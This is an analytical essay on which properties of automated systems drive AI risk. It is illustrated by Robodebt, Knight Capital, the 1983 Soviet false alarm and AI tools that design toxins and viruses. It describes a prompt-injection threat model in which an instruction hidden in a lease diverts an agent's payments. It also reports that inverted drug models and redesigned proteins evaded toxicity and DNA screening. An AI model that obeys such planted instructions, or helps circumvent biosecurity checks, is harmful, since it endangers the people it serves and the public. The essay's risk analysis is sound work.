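# Which differences between kinds of automation matter most for AI risk

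## The kinds of automation and the properties that separate them

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm, ranging from a family losing its housing support through a computer error to people losing control of the systems they built. Legislators and policy writers often use one word, usually "AI" or "automation", for all the software behind such harms, even though the programs can have very little in common. Researchers and regulators disagree about which differences between these programs change how much harm a system can do.

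### One task done in four ways

A government office that must decide who gets a housing benefit could hand the job to four quite different kinds of software.

The oldest kind is fixed-rule automation, in which software applies rules people wrote and does not change them. For example, an official turns the law into code that pays $300 to a claimant who earns under $2,000 a month and spends more than a third of it on rent. The same claim gets the same answer every time until somebody edits the code, and anyone who can read the code can find out why a claim failed. But if the official misread the law, every claimant in the same position gets the same wrong answer.

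A narrow machine-learning system also does one kind of task, but its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules someone wrote down. The office might collect 200,000 past claims, along with what officials decided, and train a model to predict the decision on a new one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit the old decisions well. The output is a score, perhaps 0.83 for "probably ineligible", which an official or a cut-off turns into a decision. If the officials were harsh on some group of claimants, the model will probably reproduce that.

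With a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the office may not need to train anything. An official pastes the claimant's letter, the payslips and the text of the law into a chat window and asks whether the claim qualifies. The same model could translate the letter into Polish or draft the reply. Its answer is text, which may be fluent but wrong, and it has no effect on the claim until the official acts on it.

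An AI agent is a general-purpose model, connected to tools, that plans and takes many steps towards a goal. Here the office builds a scaffold (ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions) and links it to the claims database, an email account and the payment system. The instruction might be as short as "clear the backlog of housing claims". Without a list of steps written beforehand, the agent opens a file, emails a landlord about a missing lease, checks the reply against tax records, issues a payment or a refusal, and goes on to the next file.

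Some writers use "agent" differently. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", and does not mention tools. Other writers count driverless cars and board-game programs as agents.

The four kinds have no fixed order from least to most dangerous, because the danger depends partly on what each system is allowed to do without human approval. If the office lets the fixed-rule program stop payments by itself but lets the agent only draft letters for an official to sign, the fixed-rule program can leave thousands of people without rent money overnight, and the agent can't.

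### Threat models and how to rank them

Comparing those two arrangements requires a threat model for each, meaning an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and how bad it would be. In an obvious one for the fixed-rule program, a programmer gets the income test wrong, the program underpays everybody with irregular hours, and nobody notices for months. In a stranger one for an agent with access to the payment system, a fraudster hides an instruction in the text of a lease, the agent follows it as if it came from the office, and the money goes to the fraudster's account. Mitchell and colleagues call this sort of attack "hijacking"; in their example the agent leaks confidential information.

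*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) follows the EU AI Act in defining risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. In an invented example, the coding error has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a given year and would cost 100,000 claimants $50 each, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100,000 × $50, or $500,000. The hijacking has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would divert $200 million, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $200,000,000, or $200,000. On these numbers, the coding error is the bigger problem and deserves attention first.

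But the office can repay the claimants once it finds the error, while the stolen money is probably gone for good. If repayment makes up nine-tenths of the underpayment, the lasting loss from the coding error drops to $50,000 and the ranking reverses. Even that figure understates the harm, since a late repayment does not help a claimant who lost their flat in the meantime. So a ranking also has to consider whether anyone can undo the harm or stop it once it has begun, and how fast it spreads before anyone checks. Spread matters especially for general-purpose models, because many companies build products on the same model and a single flaw can appear in all of them. Gipiškis and colleagues, again following the EU AI Act, include rapid spread in their definition of a systemic risk, one that threatens public health, safety or other aspects of society at large.

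Calculating expected harm is much less useful for the gravest harms. A catastrophe that has never happened has no observed frequency, so its probability is a judgment. When the severity is enormous, a small change in that judgment can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### Six properties

Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, "alone or in combination". Writers who worry about advanced AI tend to look for risk sources in learning after deployment, open-ended goals and self-modification. Three plainer properties may also be risk sources: what a system can produce, what it may do without asking, and how many cases it handles in an hour. The table defines all six properties and gives, for each, a system that has that property and little or none of the others.

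| Property | Meaning | A system with little else |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after deployment | Data that the system meets in use changes its behaviour, whether continuously, through retraining or through stored memory | A spam filter on one laptop that adapts to the messages its owner flags |
| Open-ended goal | The instruction leaves the system to choose the means, or does not say when to stop | A program that goes on improving a draft school timetable until someone closes it |
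| Self-modification | The system changes its own code, weights, permissions or successor | A sorting program on a sealed test computer that rewrites its own routine ten times and keeps the fastest version |
| What it can produce | The most harmful thing among its possible outputs | A model with frozen weights that proposes toxic molecules to a chemist, who must do all the rest |
| Authority to act | What the system can do in the world without a person's approval | A relay that cuts the current when a wire overheats |
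| Scale and speed | How many cases the system handles, and how quickly | A mail-merge program that prints a million copies of a letter an official has signed |

The boundaries between the properties are not perfectly sharp. An agent that keeps notes on past claims and consults them later is learning through stored memory, but one could also say that it is rewriting part of itself. A goal can also be open-ended in one sense but not the other. "Clear the backlog" leaves the means open but ends when the backlog is cleared, whereas "keep fraud low" never ends. Real systems also combine the properties. An agent with access to the payment system has wide authority and a loosely worded goal, and it works faster than any clerk. The table shows only that the properties don't have to occur together.

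Ranking systems on a single scale hides the properties that separate them. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face sort systems into five levels. At the first, a program only prints a model's output. At the second, the model picks between two paths; at the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs; at the fourth, it decides whether to take another step; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They argue that people cede more control at each level and that the risk to people rises accordingly.

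That is plausible for one system that moves up the scale while everything else stays the same, but much less plausible when comparing different systems. A model that chooses between "pay" and "stop paying" for a million households is on the second of five levels, while the sorting program on its sealed computer would fit the top level if a language model wrote its new routines. Mitchell and colleagues do direct their warning at code that runs "beyond predefined constraints". This helps, but the argument then depends less on who writes the code than on what the code is allowed to affect, which the table lists as authority to act.

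### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agent profiles

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each agent four scores from 0 to 5 rather than placing it on a single scale. They call these scores the agent's agentic profile.

*Autonomy* is how far the agent acts without outside direction. Its scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At 1, the system does a single automated task and a person directly oversees the rest. At 4, it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at 5 it needs no oversight. *Efficacy* is the agent's power to change its surroundings, and the score depends on both how much it can change and how much those surroundings matter. An agent with tightly limited powers gets 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it handles physical objects itself. An agent with comprehensive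 control over a physical environment gets 5. *Goal complexity* rises from a single aim that the agent pursues directly, through goals that it must break into many competing subgoals, to goals that it sets for itself. *Generality* runs from one task, such as a single game, to everything a human mind can do.

One of their worked examples is ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, which scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. It can handle requests in many fields, but a person has to start each task and check the result, and it affects the world only through what its readers do. Another example, a Waymo driverless car, scores 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but only 2 for generality. It can do little except drive, but it drives without a human at the wheel on streets full of people, where many of its actions are irreversible and it can kill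 somebody directly.

Their list partly overlaps with the six properties. Autonomy is close to authority to act. Efficacy covers part of what a system can produce and part of what it has the authority to do. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest speed, scale and reversibility as further dimensions, and the first two are also among the six properties. Goal complexity resembles open-endedness only at its top level, where the agent interprets vague objectives and generates its own. At lower levels, a goal can be complex but have a definite end, like a Waymo trip, or be simple and open-ended, like "keep fraud low". Generality mostly distinguishes narrow systems from general-purpose models. It widens the range of things a system can produce, but does not make any one of them worse.

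Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles do not score learning after deployment or self-modification. They treat profiles as dynamic, so the same base model's scores change when it is given new tools, a memory or a different setting. This works well enough when a developer makes the change and somebody updates the profile. But if the system changes in use, the profile may be out of date before anyone thinks to update it. That seems reason enough to keep learning after deployment and self-modification as properties in their own right.

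The efficacy scale also has a gap. In a "mediated" environment, a human stands between the output and the world, while a "physical" environment is made of tangible objects. A program that stops a million benefit payments fits neither description, because no human intervenes and it touches nothing tangible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools. They score it at 3 because it works mostly through people but can also act more directly by sending commands to other software. They offer the scale only as initial guidance, but a good deal of consequential software fits neither category. Asking what a system can do without a person's approval avoids this problem.

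### One name for everything

Official language in the United States has recently moved toward using one term for different kinds of automation. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The technology industry typically uses the word to mean an intellect that goes beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order instead gives it the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. A model that scores housing claims and an agent that runs a laboratory therefore both count as Super Intelligence.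 Whether the fixed-rule program qualifies is arguable.

The statutory definition was just as broad before the renaming. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers, and that existing regulations and contracts stand. A new definition could matter more. The order also requires the president's science adviser to propose one for Congress to enact, within 60 days according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will not use the new term except for a frontier language model that is at or near superintelligence, a distinction the order removes. Other rulebooks draw different boundaries, among them the EU AI Act with its "AI system"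 and the Pentagon's directive with its "autonomous weapon system".

### What a comparison of cases can show

Comparing cases that differ in one property and little else can show how much that property adds to the risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a suitable pair of AI financial advisers, one that can only recommend trades and one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Suppose both run on the same model and propose bad trades equally often. If a human reviewer catches nine in ten bad recommendations, the adviser that executes its own trades loses ten times as much because it has the authority to act. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of authority, though, because having a reviewer approve every trade also slows trading, so removing the reviewer increases both authority and speed.

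Real systems can differ in several ways at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and give both a 3 for generality. The newer system had both tools and stronger reasoning, so this comparison alone can't show how much the tools contributed.

Some properties do hardly any harm except in combination. A program that can design a poison harms nobody if no one will make the poison, and a laboratory robot that makes whatever it receives a recipe for is harmless as long as the recipes are. If the two are connected, people may die. Whichever property is added last, the program's design ability or the robot's authority to act, will seem to cause all of the harm. Changing one property at a time therefore cannot settle which is responsible, because the harm comes from the combination.

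One disaster caused by software that never learned, never chose its own means and could not alter itself is enough to show that disasters do not require any of those abilities. It does not show how common such disasters are. Even a collection of cases is a poor guide to frequency, because cases become known when somebody notices the harm and writes it up. Those who most fear self-modification are worried about an outcome that has not happened yet, so a short record of past harm is weak evidence against their view.

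## Fixed rules: Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a computer program with fixed rules to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits and to demand the money back. Hundreds of thousands of the demands had no legal basis, and many of the people who received them owed nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated the scheme for almost a year. Most of the following description of how the scheme worked comes from the overview of the commission's final report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length.

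### From tax record to debt notice

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker, but they only have to say which financial year they paid it in.

Robodebt began by comparing these two sets of records. For the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, the Department of Human Services found 866,857 cases in which a difference suggested an overpayment. It then sent the recipient a letter with the employer's figure, telling them to explain the difference online.

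If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the program divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year (26 fortnights). Where the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the program recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty. The department could then deduct the money from the person's current benefits, take their tax refund or send in debt collectors.

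In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, or $26,000 in total, then loses her job and earns nothing in the second half. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for those last 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The program divides $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and assigns her $1,000 of income in each, including the 13 when she had no work.

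Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. She would be due only $50 a fortnight on an income of $1,000, so the program calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The penalty raises this to $6,435, almost as much as the $6,500 she received in benefits.

The annual total in this example is correct, and she would have been right to confirm it, but doing so would not have protected her from a debt. The Royal Commission found that people who logged on and agreed with the employer's figure got no warning that the program would average it and raise a debt against them.

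Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits for part of a year. An expert who reported to the Commission pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students are particularly exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

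### Reversing the burden of proof

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. In the older process, compliance officers selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment records. The department raised a debt, if at all, only after these steps.

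Under Robodebt, the recipient had to do this work. Disproving a debt could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, conclude that many people had effectively no way to contest their debts.

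Many others never knew there was anything to contest. The department wrote to former recipients at the address it had on file, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaged earnings. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system (99,404 recipients) had such debts.

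The projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The Commission, as quoted by Murray and colleagues, found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase.

### The people and the money

The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. (All sums for the scheme are in Australian dollars.) Instead, the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts, according to the Royal Commission.

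Counts of the people affected vary. *Accountability and justice* estimates that 433,000 people had illegitimate debts, while Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The larger number may include people whose debts were based on payslips they had sent in.

Compensation has taken much longer. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first settlement of the class action, approved in June 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and in 2024 two claimants applied to appeal against the settlement. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another $475 million, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal and administrative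 costs could bring the total to $548.5 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the compensation, and those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost from Robodebt at more than $2.4 billion.

Refunds could not reverse all of the harm. Some people went without food to meet the demands, and some took their own lives. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) includes a category of claimants who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death.

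### How a simple formula did so much damage

The department had used income averaging for years before Robodebt without a disaster on this scale, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their real income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) notes that the calculation had not changed, although the information going into it had.

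One big difference was volume. The last stage of the trial release involved about 1,000 recipients. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as its officers used to review in a year. At that rate, the first 866,857 cases would take about 43 weeks instead of 43 years.

The other was authority to act. The program could raise a debt without an official's approval, and the state could legally enforce that debt. An officer who phoned the woman in the example, or her old employer, would probably have found the mistake in one conversation. As with the financial adviser that loses its reviewer, removing the human check increased both at once, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from each.

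Appeals did little to correct the errors. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside a number of debts, ruling that an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department complied in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

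Officials' dishonesty played a large part in Robodebt, but it mainly explains why the scheme survived for so long. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. Without automation, the same officials would have had only the old compliance staff to apply the same unlawful rule, and could have reached only a small fraction of the people.

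Bringing staff back did not help much either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to handle enquiries, but it kept the averaging. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives figures of 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the later versions of the scheme, so about four-fifths of the reviews came after the flaws had become public.

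None of this required learning after deployment, an open-ended goal or self-modification. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". Whether the EU AI Act would cover such a scheme depends on how the Act defines an AI system.

### Knight Capital and the speed of failure

Robodebt ran for four years, long enough for someone to stop it, whereas the American broker Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop its automated order router when it failed in 2012. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares that year, and the router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US financial regulator, the SEC, explains how the router failed.

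Knight's software still contained a function that the company had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight's staff installed new code that reused the switch that turned on the old function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

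When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned on the old function. It had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than US$460 million, about US$10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second by hand. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a US$2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. One more fixed rule, which automatically stopped orders at that limit, would probably have prevented most of the loss. The SEC said that speed without controls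 can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system might have contributed to the deaths of millions of people, which neither Robodebt nor Knight's router could have done. Shortly after midnight, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that an American nuclear missile was on its way, and later reported four more. The system's satellites had picked up sunlight on high-altitude clouds, at an angle that made it look like missile launches. Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack if the warning system detected incoming missiles. Relations with the United States were very bad, and earlier that month the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

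The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the alarm at the time. It is also unclear what they would have done if he had reported a genuine attack, so we can't say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But the system was simple by today's standards, and its error could still have reached people with the power to launch. Petrov had a chance to question the alarm because the system had no authority to launch anything itself.

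### Whether fixed rules deserve low priority

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes could accept all of this and still rank fixed-rule software among the lowest risks, because people can read its rules and switch it off, and it doesn't adapt when they resist it. These are real advantages, though the first two are weaker in practice than they sound.

Murray and colleagues argue that because Robodebt's algorithm was so simple, its harms were "entirely predictable from the outset". The lawyers' warning in 2014 supports this, but it had no effect once the proposal to Cabinet omitted averaging. Recipients couldn't read the rule, because the debt notices didn't explain the calculations. Knight's staff could have read the router's old code at any time in nine years.

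Still, readable rules allow remedies that other systems don't. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for experts to examine, and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit them. An outside expert could have quickly spotted Robodebt's division by 26. Faults in a large language model would be much harder to find, even if its developer published its billions of weights.

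The department also paused Robodebt in January 2017 without any technical difficulty. But it resumed the scheme after the Ombudsman reported in April that the system was consistent with the law, and it kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Knight's staff, by contrast, wanted to stop the trading but could not find the cause fast enough. Switching off a warning system is useless once a false alarm has led to a missile launch.

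The third advantage seems the most important. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission as calling Robodebt's automation "extremely rigid", because it would stay the same until people changed the rules. All the resistance to correction came from people. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil from other evidence, hoping to end the case before the judge could rule on averaging. Once the government stopped defending the practice, nobody had to overcome resistance from the program as well.

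Because it can't adapt, a fixed-rule program also can't find new ways to cause harm. The worst it can do depends on what people have connected it to. Robodebt could only raise false debts against people in the department's records, and Knight's router could only ruin Knight and disturb share prices. For most fixed-rule software this limit is far below a catastrophe, so giving it low priority is reasonable if catastrophe is the only concern. The exceptions are programs connected to something that could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear forces or, on a smaller scale, a weapon that fires by fixed rules. These deserve high priority however simple they are. Governments can at least identify them in advance, because engineers can see what they are connected to.

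The Royal Commission expected that more sophisticated AI could do more harm than Robodebt. According to iTnews, its reasons were that governments can deploy AI quickly and at scale, and that AI failures are harder to trace to their source. Speed and scale were already enough to make Robodebt a disaster, even though its central error was a division that anyone could check.

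## Narrow models with dangerous outputs: tools that design molecules and proteins

Chemists and biologists use narrow machine-learning systems to propose new molecules, proteins and even whole virus genomes. Unlike Robodebt, which could raise a debt by itself, these systems only produce designs, which harm nobody until a person makes what they describe. But the worst designs could kill a great many people.

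### The toxicity experiment of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, builds models that help to find new drugs. One of them, MegaSyn, generates candidate molecules and scores them. A molecule gains points if the model predicts that it will act on a disease and loses points if it is predicted to be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory that studies chemical and biological threats invited the company to give a talk on how such software could be misused. To prepare, the staff reversed the toxicity part of the score, so that molecules gained points for predicted toxicity.

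In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, a few milligrams of which can kill a person, and several other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins published the result in 2022 and wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". The slides of a later talk by Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduce the paper's first page.

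Nobody made any of the molecules, and the toxicity figures are only predictions. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect a tool for designing medicines, not that the new molecules are poisonous. Redirecting it was easy because a company that wants to avoid toxic drugs needs a model that can recognise toxicity, and a poisoner can use the same model.

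MegaSyn was dangerous almost entirely because of what it could produce. It had almost none of the properties that people usually fear in advanced AI. It did not learn from use, and it couldn't change its own code (the staff changed the score). One could call its search for high-scoring molecules pursuing a goal, but the search ended in a list that the model could do nothing with. Even its speed mattered less than it seems to, since a chemist could make only a small fraction of 40,000 molecules.

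### Misuse through a human

The threat model here is human misuse. Someone who wants to cause harm gets a design from the tool, obtains the materials, makes the molecule or protein, and uses it. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of harm is the chances of success at each step multiplied together.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 9 in 10 chance of finding a suitable design, a 1 in 100 chance of making it and a 1 in 2 chance of using it successfully. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220. A perfect design tool would make finding a design certain but raise the overall chance only to 1 in 200. Help that raised the chance of making the product to 1 in 10 would matter much more, because the overall chance would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 22.

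In *A different shade of grey*, an early criticism of the 2022 experiment, von Csefalvay (2022) used this logic to object that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents without AI. An attacker who would settle for an existing agent gains little from a list of new ones.

The objection is weaker if a new design also makes a later step easier. Many companies make molecules to order, and according to the 2022 paper there were "few if any checks" to stop them from making extremely toxic new ones (reported in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). Any checks that do exist may work by recognising known dangers, so a new design could get past them. Researchers at Microsoft have since tested this for proteins.

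### Whether DNA suppliers catch redesigned toxins

A laboratory that needs a particular protein can order DNA encoding it from a specialist company. Many of these companies use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order reveals what someone wants and who they are.

Around October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to investigate whether AI could defeat this software. Their team took 72 harmful proteins, including the poison ricin and proteins that help viruses infect people, and used openly available design tools to generate about 76,000 altered versions. They aimed to change each protein's sequence while preserving its structure and perhaps its function. They tested these versions on the screening software. According to Science News' *AI-designed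 proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have worked.

The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. One tool caught only about 23 per cent of the altered proteins (Ticong 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*). Most of the software's makers then issued updates, which raised average detection to 72 per cent.

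Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, report a higher figure of 97 per cent after the updates, but only for the versions that computer models rated more likely to keep their function. This is probably the better measure of safety, since a toxin that no longer works is harmless. But it depends on those ratings being right, and it can't be compared directly with the 23 per cent, which is one tool's result on a broader set of proteins.

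AI design tools exposed a serious weakness, and software updates fixed most of it. Some suppliers still don't screen their orders, and the updates do nothing about that. The updates also may not help much against entirely new proteins. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says current software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous is still a significant challenge.

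Attempts to order dangerous proteins seem to be very rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. This is reassuring about ordinary criminals but less so about governments, which might not need a commercial supplier. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy worries that attention to software flaws distracts from secret state weapons programmes.

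### AI-designed virus genomes

Researchers have also used AI to design complete viruses, a step up from proteins. In a paper that *Science* published in August 2026, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models called Evo to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team started from a natural phage with fewer than 6,000 letters of DNA, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. The models generated thousands of candidates, and the team built nearly 300. Sixteen produced viable viruses, according to CAS, a chemistry information service.

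The work had a medical purpose. Bacteria often evolve resistance to a single phage, but a mixture of the 16 designed phages overcame resistance in *E. coli*. Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) reports that a few of the designs also had higher fitness than the natural phage.

These viruses are no danger to people. They infect only *E. coli* and are more than 90 per cent similar to existing phages, and the researchers had not trained the model on viruses that infect plants or animals. But Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that these precautions were largely voluntary. The model is also free to download, and other researchers have already adapted it for other tasks.

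Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford work, defends the open release. He acknowledges that bad actors could use modified versions, but argues that existing pathogens are a greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce. He adds that AI tools help to defend against natural pandemics and deliberate attacks. His argument seems right about the present, but it is a weaker defence of releasing future versions, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, and nobody knows how quickly the designs will improve. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that it is unclear whether the first signs that AI can design viruses would mean it could do so fully six months or a year later.

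Evo is one of many biological design tools, models that learn mostly from biological data such as DNA sequences and protein structures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

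### The laboratory bottleneck

The main objection to worrying about these tools is that design was never the hard part. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and people who know how to use them, and software can't supply these. The phage work supports this view. The team had a working model and expert staff, yet about 95 per cent of the genomes they built failed. CAS concludes that making viable viruses is now a bigger barrier to a phage therapy than computing, and that the number of designs to build and test rises steeply with genome length.

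In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, accepts part of this objection. He argues that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and that attackers would still depend on the biological supply chain. But he thinks biologists who dismiss the danger are wrong, because the tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways.

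His best evidence is that a much larger share of designs now work. For proteins meant to bind to a chosen target, he puts the best success rate at about one in a thousand in 2022 and one in two in 2025. A team that once had to test a thousand designs, on average, to find a working one now has to test two. Better design tools therefore also reduce the laboratory work, which the objection treats as a separate obstacle. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* makes the same point about research on viruses, where models can increasingly predict results that once required experiments on animals. Still, a binding protein is much simpler than a virus, and the phage team's success rate was about one in 19.

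General-purpose models might help with the rest of the work. AI agents can already run biology software and analyse data. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of such skills, predicts that agents will plan experiments and operate protein-design tools as they improve. Pappas reports a concern that future agents could coach people without expertise in biological design.

The companies' own assessments have changed too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its 2025 models as well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and today's models as more capable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's newest model "highly capable" on its biology tests but found no distinct jump over earlier models.

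High scores on such tests don't establish that a model would help someone make a weapon. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Real cases are scarce, but Anthropic has disclosed five in which researchers used its Claude models for biological work that could aid weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company banned the accounts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. These cases are good evidence that people with scientific training want this kind of help, but much weaker evidence that an untrained person could succeed with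 it.

The bottleneck therefore protects best against a lone amateur and much less against a trained team. It also weakens faster if both kinds of AI improve together. If a design tool doubles the chance of success at one step and a general-purpose model triples it at another, the overall chance rises sixfold.

### Ranking narrow systems against general ones

Being narrow doesn't limit how harmful a system's worst output could be. Ranking most narrow systems below general ones is sensible, since a spam filter or a model that scores housing claims can't produce anything that would help kill thousands of people. But ranking every narrow system this way would place Evo below an ordinary chatbot.

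A general agent that can use design tools has all their dangers as well as its own. Someone could defend the ranking on these grounds, and they are a good reason to worry about such agents, but they don't justify neglecting the tools. A skilled biologist can use the tools without an agent, and they can be harder to control. Nobody can ban a user who runs a downloaded copy of Evo, whereas Anthropic could ban the accounts in its five cases because it controls access to Claude.

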